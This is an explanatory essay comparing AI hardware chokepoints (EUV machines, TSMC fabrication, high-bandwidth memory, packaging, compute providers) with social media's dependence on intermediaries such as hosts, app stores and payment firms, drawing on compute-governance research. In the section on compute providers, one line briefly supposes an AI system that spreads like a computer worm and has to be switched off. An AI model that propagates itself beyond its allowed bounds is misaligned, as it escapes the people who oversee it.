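# AI hardware chokepoints as a governance lever, compared with social media

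## What social platforms run on and what frontier AI runs on

AI hardware chokepoints are essential steps in making and running AI computers, each controlled by one or a few firms. One Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest chip patterns. One Taiwanese company fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies supply most of the fast memory that goes into them. Governments have begun to use these chokepoints to influence who can build advanced AI. In the best-known case, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it has since both tightened and loosened the restrictions.

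People often contrast this power with the regulation of social media. Governments spent years trying to regulate Facebook, YouTube and similar services through rules on content, privacy and competition, and the supply of servers played little part. Many people conclude that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, gives governments a physical point of control that they lacked with social media. The claims about social media and AI both depend first on what the machines are, who makes them and how easily a buyer can switch suppliers.

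### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that a product or service cannot do without and that few actors control. Every website needs electricity, but electricity is not a chokepoint because so many plants generate it that no single seller can dictate terms to a website.

The usual starting point in the academic literature is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). It observes that new members of global finance, information and trade networks join nodes that already have many connections, because that is cheaper or because everybody else is there, so over time most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everybody. The state can also shut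 others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Firms build the hubs for efficiency and profit, and the power that states gain over other countries is a by-product.

Their clearest case is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. When they agreed, the United States and its European allies could demand information from SWIFT and have it cut off a country's banks, which then had no comparable alternative.

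Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use this power only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies capable of giving the order. In their internet example, the United States only partly met the second condition. It could oblige American internet firms to hand over information, but it had no institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut out of the network. They add in a footnote that they do not expect hubs of this kind to form where a commodity has many suppliers and its buyers need no shared infrastructure, a description that fits the market for servers quite well.

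Farrell and Newman's two cases do not include chips, and they mention supply chains only as an area where anecdotal evidence suggests something similar. The fit is imperfect because SWIFT's power comes from its wide use, while the power of a machine's only maker comes from the lack of another supplier, which Farrell and Newman treat as an older and separate source of leverage. Both effects still carry over, since a government with authority over a sole supplier can require it to report its customers or to refuse some of them.

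### Ordinary servers from many sellers

Mark Zuckerberg launched TheFacebook at Harvard on 4 February 2004 on a single server that cost $85 a month, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How They Got Here*. By the end of March the site had 31,000 users and ran on five servers for $450 a month, or about one and a half cents per user. In April the founders moved it to a small hosting company, and by the following January it had 1.3 million users. In an interview in Xconomy's *The Flexibility to Explore* (2012), Zuckerberg recalled that the $85 was the limiting factor in opening at new schools, but a few hundred dollars a month removed that limit. No supplier was in a position to refuse him servers, and an official trying to find the next such site among all the others on rented machines would have had no physical sign to look for.

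Facebook eventually outgrew standard equipment, but this changed less than one might expect because it gave its own designs away. Facebook's *Building efficient data centers with the Open Compute Project* (2011) recounts how a team that began with three people spent two years designing servers, power supplies, racks and battery backup for a new data center in Prineville, Oregon. The data center used 38 percent less energy than the company's existing sites for the same work and cost 24 percent less. Facebook (2011) published the specifications and mechanical drawings under the name Open Compute Project, an industry forum for sharing hardware designs. It also announced that Dell would design and build servers to the specification and that Synnex would sell them too. *To boost innovation, Facebook opens server designs* (Ortutay and Metz, 2011) reports that Facebook said it wanted to make life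 easier for startups and hoped to gain from other people's improvements.

A company can publish a design and still keep rivals out if its advantage lies elsewhere. Facebook's advantage was its users. Farrell and Newman use the company as an example of a hub because a competitor with a better or less intrusive product still struggles when one person gains little by moving unless everyone else moves too. Social media did develop concentrated power, but that power came from the connections between users, which controls on equipment would not have affected.

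Facebook and its partners put tens of millions of dollars into the Prineville designs, so running a global platform was never cheap, even if starting one was. The many server builders also relied on only a few processor makers, two of which, AMD and Intel, worked with Facebook on the project. But banks, shops and universities used the same general-purpose processors (Goldman Sachs and Fidelity both endorsed the Open Compute Project in Facebook's announcement), so a government that rationed them to restrain social media would have rationed computing for the whole economy.

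The internet has physical hubs. Farrell and Newman report that roughly 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic, and that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Because the cables carry every kind of traffic, a government with authority over them can listen in or black out a region, but it can do very little about how one platform ranks its posts. Some writers see better control points for social media elsewhere, such as in app stores. While the platforms were growing, they did not depend on any scarce machine that a regulator could have withheld from them alone. They have since become large buyers of AI chips for the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

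### Compute, training and inference

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute, along with the skilled people all three require. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy easily. Compute is the computing power that runs the algorithms on the data, and it comes from physical machines. Analysts measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

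Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. Training and inference need very different numbers of chips at one time.

A frontier training project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer, as a rough calculation shows. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each (one of the formats Epoch AI describes as common today), fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so four chips can hold the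 model. An operator would use more than four, to leave working memory and to answer quickly, and would probably take a standard server with eight chips or a rack with 72. One running copy therefore needs roughly a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the chips in a 100,000-chip training cluster. A popular service runs many copies at once, and its total can become very large, but the copies don't have to be in one place.

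Chips of different generations are not comparable one for one, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. If a stock contains *n* chips of a given type, and each can perform *r* operations a second, the conversion is

H100-equivalents = *n* × (*r* ÷ the H100's operations per second),

summed over all the types in the stock. Epoch AI uses each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic and warns that the result is approximate. It works best for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. In inference the speed of the memory often matters more, and the gap is no longer small: in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed an estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on long tasks with many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. A government that tracks H100-equivalents alone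 would underestimate how fast the ability to run models is growing.

### The AI chip chain, from design to rental

The chain starts with the design of AI accelerators, processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design them, and most of these companies own no chip factory. By the end of 2025 the five had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and, on Epoch AI's estimate, for over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Google came second by volume, mainly with chips for its own data centers. Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain, made about 6 percent of the chips in 2025. According to Epoch AI, these figures are estimates because companies mostly do not disclose unit sales, and it infers those of Nvidia and AMD from revenue.

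Nvidia's lead at this step may be less secure than the number implies. Google develops its accelerator, the TPU, with the American firm Broadcom. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, or 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. Amazon gets design help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun to ship a first chip for OpenAI. Design is the one narrow step where newcomers are arriving, but they still depend on the chain because they send their designs to the same factory as Nvidia.

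That factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines, which weigh about 165 tons each. This step has the fewest suppliers and affects the most producers, since both the chip fabricator and the memory makers depend on these machines.

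Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. It makes nearly all AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, although it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. AI still accounts for a minority of advanced production, with the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) taking only about 12 percent of the advanced logic made in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A government that wants to control AI at this step has to regulate wafers by the type of chip printed on them, because a limit on total output would hit phone makers first.

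An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The four American designers bought over 90 percent of the supply by value in 2025, a larger share than before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces part of the increase to American policy. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, as buyers stocked up before new export controls effectively closed that market.

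In advanced packaging, the maker mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, so that data can move between them over thousands of short connections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* attributes essentially all capacity for CoWoS, a form of this packaging, to TSMC. Epoch AI's estimates of the share the four designers consume range from 80–85 percent after TSMC's expansion in 2025 to over 90 percent for the year as a whole. On either estimate, AI chips use the large majority of this capacity, so a control on it would affect few other customers.

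The shortage has moved along this chain. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its monthly output, which rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory then became the limit, with all three makers effectively sold out and the shortage likely to last through 2027. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to tighten next, as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to a finer manufacturing process. Such a bottleneck differs from a chokepoint because it is a matter of quantity, and new plants can relieve it within a year or two. TSMC remained the only firm that mattered in packaging even after increasing its output almost fivefold. A shortage does make a government's cutoff more effective, because the buyer cannot find spare supply elsewhere.

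The supply chain is less concentrated after packaging, which makes the later stages poor chokepoints for regulators. Firms such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn assemble the chips into servers and racks, much as Dell and others did for Facebook's designs. Epoch AI's component estimates exclude this assembly stage, along with networking, cooling and buildings.

Data centers are more promising because of their size. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and it has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts before cooling. A load that large is hard to connect to the grid in secret, at least in countries where power companies answer questions about it. The sites are also geographically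 concentrated. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs data that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China.

Owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the four largest owners of AI compute at the end of 2025, but its *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they train and run their models on. They rent from compute providers, firms that own data centers and sell the use of them. Colossus 1, the record holder of September 2024, belongs to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Rental gives governments another source of information, since providers know who their customers are. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not settle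 who uses it, because customers can reach many of the systems through the cloud from anywhere.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Some of the data show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin begin to count. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI, so a rule on chips in general would reach many more firms than the handful that train the most capable systems.

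Farrell and Newman's condition about jurisdiction is harder to meet here than it would be if the supply chain were entirely American. Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Micron are American, but ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Control over the chain is strongest when several governments act together, as with SWIFT, where the United States needed European agreement. Each government also has its own exporters to consider.

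The table sets the early social platforms beside frontier AI as it stood in 2025 and 2026.

| | Social platforms, 2004–2011 | Frontier AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | None specific to the platforms; they ran on general-purpose servers | AI accelerators, and behind them EUV machines, advanced fabrication, HBM and advanced packaging |
| Number of suppliers | Many server builders and hosting firms; few processor makers | One for EUV machines; one with about 90% of advanced fabrication and nearly all CoWoS packaging; three for HBM |
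| Replaceability | High: a customer refused by one seller could buy or rent the same thing from another | Low at the narrow steps, higher for chip design and server assembly |
| Visibility | Low at the start: one rented server among countless others | High for training sites that draw 100 megawatts or more; low for a single running copy of a model |

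## The view that chips give governments a lever they lacked

Governments can regulate software, but they cannot stop people from copying it. Some researchers argue that frontier AI is easier to control because it also depends on physical hardware that few firms can make. Sastry and colleagues set out the fullest version of this argument in February 2024. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research institute) and several universities. They all argue that compute gives policymakers a better point of control than AI's other inputs, but they differ considerably over which controls, if any, would be a good idea.

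### Four properties of compute

The argument starts from four properties of compute. A government can find large amounts of it (detectability), keep particular people from using it (excludability) and measure it (quantifiability), and has only a few suppliers to deal with (supply chain concentration).

AI data centers are detectable because they are large. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip H100 cluster announced by Amazon's cloud business. The standard server holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The largest site in June 2025 had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, which would draw about 380 megawatts on the same servers (300,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts), though newer chips do more work per watt. A site that draws this much power needs heavy cooling equipment, construction permits and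 an agreement with a power company. Sastry and colleagues expect that satellite images would reveal most data centers. Pilz and Heim, two of those colleagues, estimated that only around 140 sites of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for a small office to watch.

Satellite images are limited evidence of AI computing, because most large data centers hold ordinary servers and a photograph of the roof doesn't establish what is inside. An operator could also build underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

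Officials can see a training cluster while it is still being built, often long before there is a model to release. A social platform is also easy to find, because its owners advertise it to attract users, but officials notice it only once people are using it.

Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Anyone who wants to use a chip must own it or rent time on it, and whoever has it can unplug it. Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that while one customer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Even hackers who break into a cluster lose access once the owner notices and expels them. By contrast, once someone has published data or an algorithm, removing the original does nothing about the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s.

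Like the RSA algorithm, a social platform's code can be copied, and so can its posts, which people can put on another site within minutes of their removal. A government can block the platform's site, but this also restricts what its users may read and whom they may talk to. Denying a company chips has no comparable effect on the general public.

Governments can write precise rules for chips because inspectors can count them and each type has known specifications for speed, memory and communication with other chips. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with talent, which also matters a great deal to AI but which nobody measures well. Citation counts, for example, favor older researchers and some fields over others.

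Social media platforms can also be measured, by accounts, posts and hours of viewing, but none of these measures is a good proxy for harm. A platform with a billion posts may be less harmful than one with a million, so to judge harm a regulator has to look at what the posts contain or how the software ranks them. Sastry and colleagues consider training compute a good rough proxy for risk in general-purpose frontier models, whose abilities grow fairly predictably with compute, but a poor one for some specialized models.

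The last property, concentration, is found among the suppliers of machines in AI and among the platforms themselves in social media. Newcomers can't easily join the AI suppliers. Sastry and colleagues note that EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. The platforms are concentrated because of their hold on users. A regulator who wants to restrain an AI developer can therefore often go to a supplier that has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but restraining Facebook means dealing with Facebook itself.

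The table shows how Sastry and colleagues scored compute, data, algorithms and trained models. They did not score social platforms, so the two columns on the right roughly extend their test to a large platform's users and posts. The platform's code belongs with algorithms.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model | Platform's users | Platform's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
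| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low | High, once there are many | High if public, low if private |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium, at a cost to their freedom | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium: easy to count, hard to judge |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | High | High | Low: anyone can write one |

The trained model's low scores explain why people who hold this view want to act so early. Governments regulate most products by restricting harmful uses or holding makers liable. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI but doubt that they are enough for the most severe risks. One copy of a model runs on so little compute that the authorities may never find it, and a developer can publish the model's weights (the trained parameters) or lose them to thieves. Some harms also don't depend on how widely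 a model is used. A single user with a capable enough model might obtain the design of a new pathogen, and that design can spread without further use of the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar difficulty by regulating the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

The case for controlling inputs such as chips is strongest for harms that a regulator cannot undo afterwards. It is weaker for addiction, harassment and political division on social media. These come from years of wide use, so a regulator who acts after launch can still do a lot of good.

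### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that control of compute would help governments see who is developing and using advanced AI, influence who gets to build what, and respond when somebody breaks the rules. They call these abilities visibility, allocation and enforcement.

A government could gain visibility by requiring reports from anyone who assembles a very large cluster. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to disclose the existence, location and total computing power of such clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a registry in which chip makers and resellers would record each transfer of an AI chip. They say good figures on compute could also help rival states avoid a mistake like one from the Cold War, when wrong American estimates of Soviet missile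 numbers created political pressure for more American missiles.

The nearest equivalent for a social platform would have been a requirement to disclose its user numbers, its ranking software and what it knew about harm. Disclosure can be valuable, but it depends on the firm's honesty, and no equipment supplier has records that could serve as a check. It also does little about new platforms, which look like any other site on a rented server.

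Allocation means steering AI development by influencing who gets compute and how much. A government could give researchers who build defenses against cyberattacks or pandemics cheap time on a public cluster, so that protective tools arrive before dangerous ones. Because compute is expensive and one project's use of it leaves less for others, such a grant changes what people can build. Governments could also direct compute toward poorer countries or away from rivals, as the United States has done with its export controls. The most drastic option that Sastry and colleagues mention is a legal limit on the number of AI chips made each year, which would slow the whole field.

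In 2006, providing free public servers for a social network without advertising would have cost little, but it would have had little effect because new networks did not lack servers.

A government could enforce safety rules by ordering a data center to stop serving a developer who is training a model without the required safety measures. Training takes thousands of chips working together, so the developer could not continue on a few spare machines. More ambitious proposals would build limits into the chips, for example on how many can connect to one another. Authorities already shut down websites that sell illegal drugs in a similar way, by having the host turn off the servers, even though the owners are often anonymous. The same order would have stopped a small social site for perhaps a day or two, until it rented servers from someone else. If a platform was large enough to own its data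 centers, governments could fine it, sue it or block the whole service.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

Much of this depends on the firms that rent out computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving these compute providers their own legal duties. They compare the providers to airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules, and each of these duties has a counterpart in the data center.

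As securers, providers would protect the models on their machines against theft and sabotage, with guards and locked buildings as well as cybersecurity. This is partly to keep the other controls effective, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it on a modest number of chips elsewhere, where rules about large clusters don't apply. Heim and colleagues also worry that attacks on widely used models could take down dozens of critical services at once.

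Record keeping would mostly draw on information that providers already hold, because they bill by the hour of chip use and know how much each customer has used and who paid. After an incident, investigators could use these records to trace a model back to a person or company. Executive Order 14110 began to create a record-keeping duty by requiring American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the duty to domestic customers at the same scale.

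To verify what a customer declares, the provider would establish the customer's identity, as a bank does under money-laundering rules, and compare the declared use with the pattern of activity on the machines. It can do some of this checking without reading the customer's code or data. A cluster used for inference, such as answering users' questions, constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that trains a model reads mainly from local storage. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably develop ways to tell large-scale training from inference and to calculate the compute consumed. They do not think providers can currently tell which data went into a model, or whether a developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's material.

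A provider would enforce the rules by refusing service. It could deny chips to an unlicensed developer, decline to host a model that broke the rules, or switch off a system that had begun to spread like a computer worm.

These duties would cover few customers, because Heim and colleagues aim them at workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies that hosted social platforms could not have done the same work with so little intrusion. A hosting company in 2005 could see how much traffic a site had, but heavy traffic was as likely to come from a popular recipe site as from a harmful network. To tell them apart, the company would have had to read its customers' content.

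The obvious weakness is that the provider and the AI developer are sometimes the same company, or close partners. Google, for example, has a strong incentive to supply its own researchers with computing power even when their work is risky. Heim and colleagues insist that the duties must cover internal use, so that a company can't avoid them by not calling itself a customer. That closes the legal gap, but the company would still be inspecting itself, so a regulator would need its own way to check the records. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that AI work could move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopt the scheme.

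### Suleyman's condition and Harris's nuclear comparison

Support for the idea extends beyond policy researchers. Mustafa Suleyman, who cofounded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection AI, told the Financial Times in September 2023 that Nvidia's chips were "an incredibly practical chokepoint". *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption* (Gordon, 2023) reports that he wanted the United States to require every buyer of Nvidia chips to accept at least the commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July. Those included testing models rigorously before release, investing in cybersecurity and developing ways to reveal AI-generated content.

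The proposal would turn a voluntary promise into a condition of sale, and it would reach Nvidia's customers in any country. Suleyman put the odds of new American legislation at "very low", which helps explain the appeal of acting through a supplier. He also had an interest in the proposal, because his company, Inflection, was one of the seven signatories and the condition would have bound competitors to promises it had already made. Nvidia had also joined Inflection's funding round in June. These interests don't make the mechanism unsound, but they suggest that a condition on chip sales will benefit some companies in the industry, and that those companies may help to write it.

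Tristan Harris came to the subject from social media. He is a former design ethicist at Google who cofounded the Center for Humane Technology and appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020). In March 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that he and his cofounder Aza Raskin turned to AI after people inside the AI companies called them in January 2023 to warn of a large jump in capabilities. He described social media as "a little baby AI" and said it had done great damage just by choosing which posts people saw.

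In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) said of social media, "I don't want us to make the same mistake with AI." He blames that mistake on a business model that rewarded companies for holding people's attention and on a public that doubted the consequences until it was late, neither of which involves hardware. He cites the nuclear test ban, with its infrastructure for mutual monitoring, as proof that countries can turn back from a dangerous race, but he does not mention chips.

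Harris made the link to chips in *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a 2026 episode of his podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. His guests were Janet Egan and Tim Fist, who both helped write *Governing Through the Cloud*. When Egan described security features that already exist on AI chips, Harris compared them to uranium that would send one signal in a power plant and another in a weapon. He added that the scheme would fail if there were undeclared stocks, which he called "dark uranium".

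Egan's answers show that chips cannot yet do what Harris's comparison assumes. Existing chips let a willing user prove certain claims about what ran on them, whereas Harris imagined uranium that would report on its owner automatically. When he suggested that monitors might tell the training of a new model from the running of an old one, she replied that early research could distinguish training from inference but perhaps not identify which model was being trained. She also thought there was probably already a lot of untracked compute in the world.

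Fist offered a closer parallel, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles. The two sides installed an X-ray scanner at a Soviet missile factory to measure the diameter of what left it on rail cars. The images showed whether a missile was banned without revealing the rest of its design. Chip monitoring would need the same balance, since neither the United States nor China would accept inspections that exposed its best AI models. Fist thinks it is feasible because so few firms are involved, and said that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's share of computing capacity is well below that, so inspecting only Nvidia's chips would miss more than his figure implies.

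Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, quoted by Sastry and colleagues, argued in 2023 that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which are physical and therefore countable, because its essence is conceptual. Advocates of compute governance would agree that algorithms are conceptual but point out that chips are physical. Chips are, however, far more common than enriched uranium. The introduction to an interview with Heim, *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, draws this contrast and presents limits on access to supercomputers as perhaps the best available option. If the nuclear analogy holds at all, it holds for large clusters of specialized chips.

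Harris also told The Great Simplification that nuclear deterrence has been stable because a person must decide to launch, whereas AI systems may act in ways nobody chose. He told Egan and Fist that the concentration that makes monitoring possible is itself a problem, because so few companies hold so much power.

### A regulator learns of a 100,000-chip cluster

Suppose American law gave a regulator all the powers that Sastry, Heim and their coauthors discuss, which are more than it provided when they wrote. The regulator then hears that a company plans a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips.

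The regulator could first intervene at the purchase. The order amounts to 12,500 eight-chip servers, and Nvidia knows who placed it. The regulator could require Nvidia to report the sale, and require the buyer to name the eventual users and accept safety conditions of the kind Suleyman wanted. It could also forbid the sale, and the buyer would struggle to get that many chips elsewhere. If the company were Google, there would be no such sale to forbid, because Google designs its own accelerators. The regulator would have to act on Google directly, act through Google's design partner Broadcom, or persuade Taiwan to act through TSMC.

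The next stage is building the data center, which may cost billions of dollars. Planning documents give its location, floor area and cooling equipment, and satellite images show whether the construction matches them. The regulator can ask the company to declare what the building is for. But the power to refuse a construction permit usually belongs to local officials who know little about AI, so the regulator would need their cooperation. A company that already owns a suitable data center can skip this stage.

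A connection to the grid is harder to avoid. The servers alone would draw about 128 megawatts (12,500 × 10.2 kilowatts), and the utility needs to know well in advance how large the load will be and when it will start. The utility can pass that information on, and it can delay or refuse the connection. Some operators generate their own power with gas turbines, so the utility can't block them, but outsiders can notice the extra machinery and fuel supply. Outsiders can't tell from the building or the power demand which model the company intends to train.

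Once the cluster is running, the regulator can estimate what it is able to produce:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × time.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s averaging a third of full speed would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which would have exceeded the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110. The operator's records would show who used the chips and for how long, and the chips' activity patterns would suggest whether they were training models or serving users. The regulator could demand safety test results at set points and order the operator to halt the run if the results were bad.

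Control over chips gives a government much less power once the training run ends, because the finished model fits on a server or two and ordering the cluster to shut down does nothing about copies held elsewhere. The regulator would still have had warning at every earlier stage, unlike with TheFacebook, which ran on one rented server in 2004.

### Limits that the proponents concede

Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses of compute controls themselves. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the computing power needed for any given ability, so models that need a large cluster today will later run on equipment that nobody controls. Some specialized models, including military ones, could be dangerous with little compute. Strict controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build a separate supply chain. Monitoring can also invade privacy and leak commercial secrets,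 and control over compute can concentrate power in whoever holds it. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, reserve compute controls for risks that justify action in advance, and regularly review which technologies the controls cover.

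## The view that social media had chokepoints too

Regulators had no scarce machine to withhold from Facebook, but a social platform still depends on other companies. Most people reach it through an app from Apple's or Google's store, over a connection from an internet provider. Unless the platform is very large, a hosting firm runs its servers. A domain registry keeps its name in the directory that browsers use to find it, and payment firms and advertising networks handle its money. A government with authority over one of these companies could order it to drop the platform, much as the United States and its European allies could get SWIFT to cut off a country's banks.

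If social media had chokepoints too, governments always had a lever over it but lacked the will or the legal room to use it. The evidence for this view comes from legal scholarship about the internet, much of it older than the debate about AI chips, and from a few cases in which companies or governments cut off a platform.

### Zittrain's five stages

A year before Facebook existed, *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) identified five possible points of intervention as data travels across the internet: the source, the source's internet provider, the large networks in the middle, the recipient's provider and the recipient's own computer. For each point, Zittrain considered whom the law could hold responsible and whether an order would work in practice. His examples were mostly pornography and pirated music.

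The person who posts illegal material is the most clearly responsible, but may be anonymous, abroad or one of thousands doing the same thing. Companies are easier to reach. American law required pornography producers to keep records of their performers' ages and to advertise that they did so. A web search for the law's citation in December 2002 returned about 113,000 results, most of them apparently statements of compliance.

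The companies that host other people's material are also easy to find, but their legal obligations depended on the type of complaint. Under Section 230, which Congress passed in the 1990s, a person defamed online had practically no claim against the host. For copyright, Congress passed a law in 1998 that protected hosts from damages if they promptly removed material after a complaint, and notices from publishers soon became routine. So a record company could get results from a hosting firm when a defamed person dealing with the same firm could not. This is probably the best support in Zittrain's paper for the idea that governments lacked legal room to act, since Congress had created the difference itself.

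Controls on the recipient's computer work only if its owner installs the filter, as employers and parents sometimes do. Zittrain thought the most neglected point of control was the recipient's internet provider. The provider is always local, so its government can reach its equipment and assets. The market was also concentrated. The ten largest providers in the United States had more than 66 percent of it by revenue at the end of 2000, and many small providers resold the service of larger ones. China and Saudi Arabia already filtered the internet at the provider level.

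### The Pennsylvania blocking law

Pennsylvania tried the same method in February 2002, for child pornography only. Under its new law, the state attorney general could notify an internet provider that such material was accessible through its service, and the provider then had five business days to block it. The first two violations were misdemeanors and any later one was a felony. Providers had no duty to search for the material themselves.

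The first publicly known demand went to WorldCom, which refused to act on informal notices. The attorney general then got a court order covering five sites. Some went offline within days, perhaps because WorldCom had alerted the companies hosting them. WorldCom blocked two others for all its subscribers because, it said, it couldn't separate its Pennsylvania customers from the rest.

Zittrain expected the law to run into trouble in court. Child pornography has little constitutional protection, but the judge who ordered a block needed to find only probable cause, heard only the state's side and set no end date, and nobody told the site's owner. Zittrain compared this with ordering truck drivers to take a newspaper to the town dump because a judge, without hearing the publisher, thought it probably contained something obscene. The law also changed what people in other states could see, and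 the Constitution limits how far one state may regulate commerce in the others. He thought better technology and fairer procedures could fix many of these defects, and that control by providers might then spread to copyright, gambling and other matters.

A federal court in Philadelphia struck down Pennsylvania's law in September 2004, in a case that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had brought with others. In trying to block fewer than 400 sites, providers had cut off more than a million innocent ones, largely because many unrelated sites share a single numerical address. The judge found that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. The state lost even though it had targeted about the least defensible material on the internet and used a point of control that worked.

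### Enforcement by private agreement

Companies can refuse customers without a court order, so they attract pressure from people who would probably lose in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes a chain of firms between a speaker and an audience and gives examples of pressure at nearly every link. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the company that directed visitors to its web address stopped doing so, and PayPal and other payment firms stopped processing donations.

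Firms further from the user have less reason to resist, according to EFF, and defending one customer in court often costs more than the customer pays. These firms also tend to cut off more than the complaint covers. When Microsoft complained about a single document on the site Cryptome, the hosting company took down the whole site because it had no way to remove one file. When the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a parody site, a network company further up the chain disconnected the site's host, which also took down hundreds of unrelated websites.

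Copyright and trademark owners have used the chain of online intermediaries most systematically. In January 2012 millions of people joined an online protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act, an American bill that would have let courts order internet providers, search engines, payment firms and advertising networks to cut off foreign pirate sites. Congress dropped the bill. Tusikov (2016), in *Chokepoints*, argues that a small group of corporations put much of it into effect anyway, through secret "handshake agreements" that the United States and other governments tacitly backed. In this account, large internet firms became regulators for powerful owners of intellectual property.

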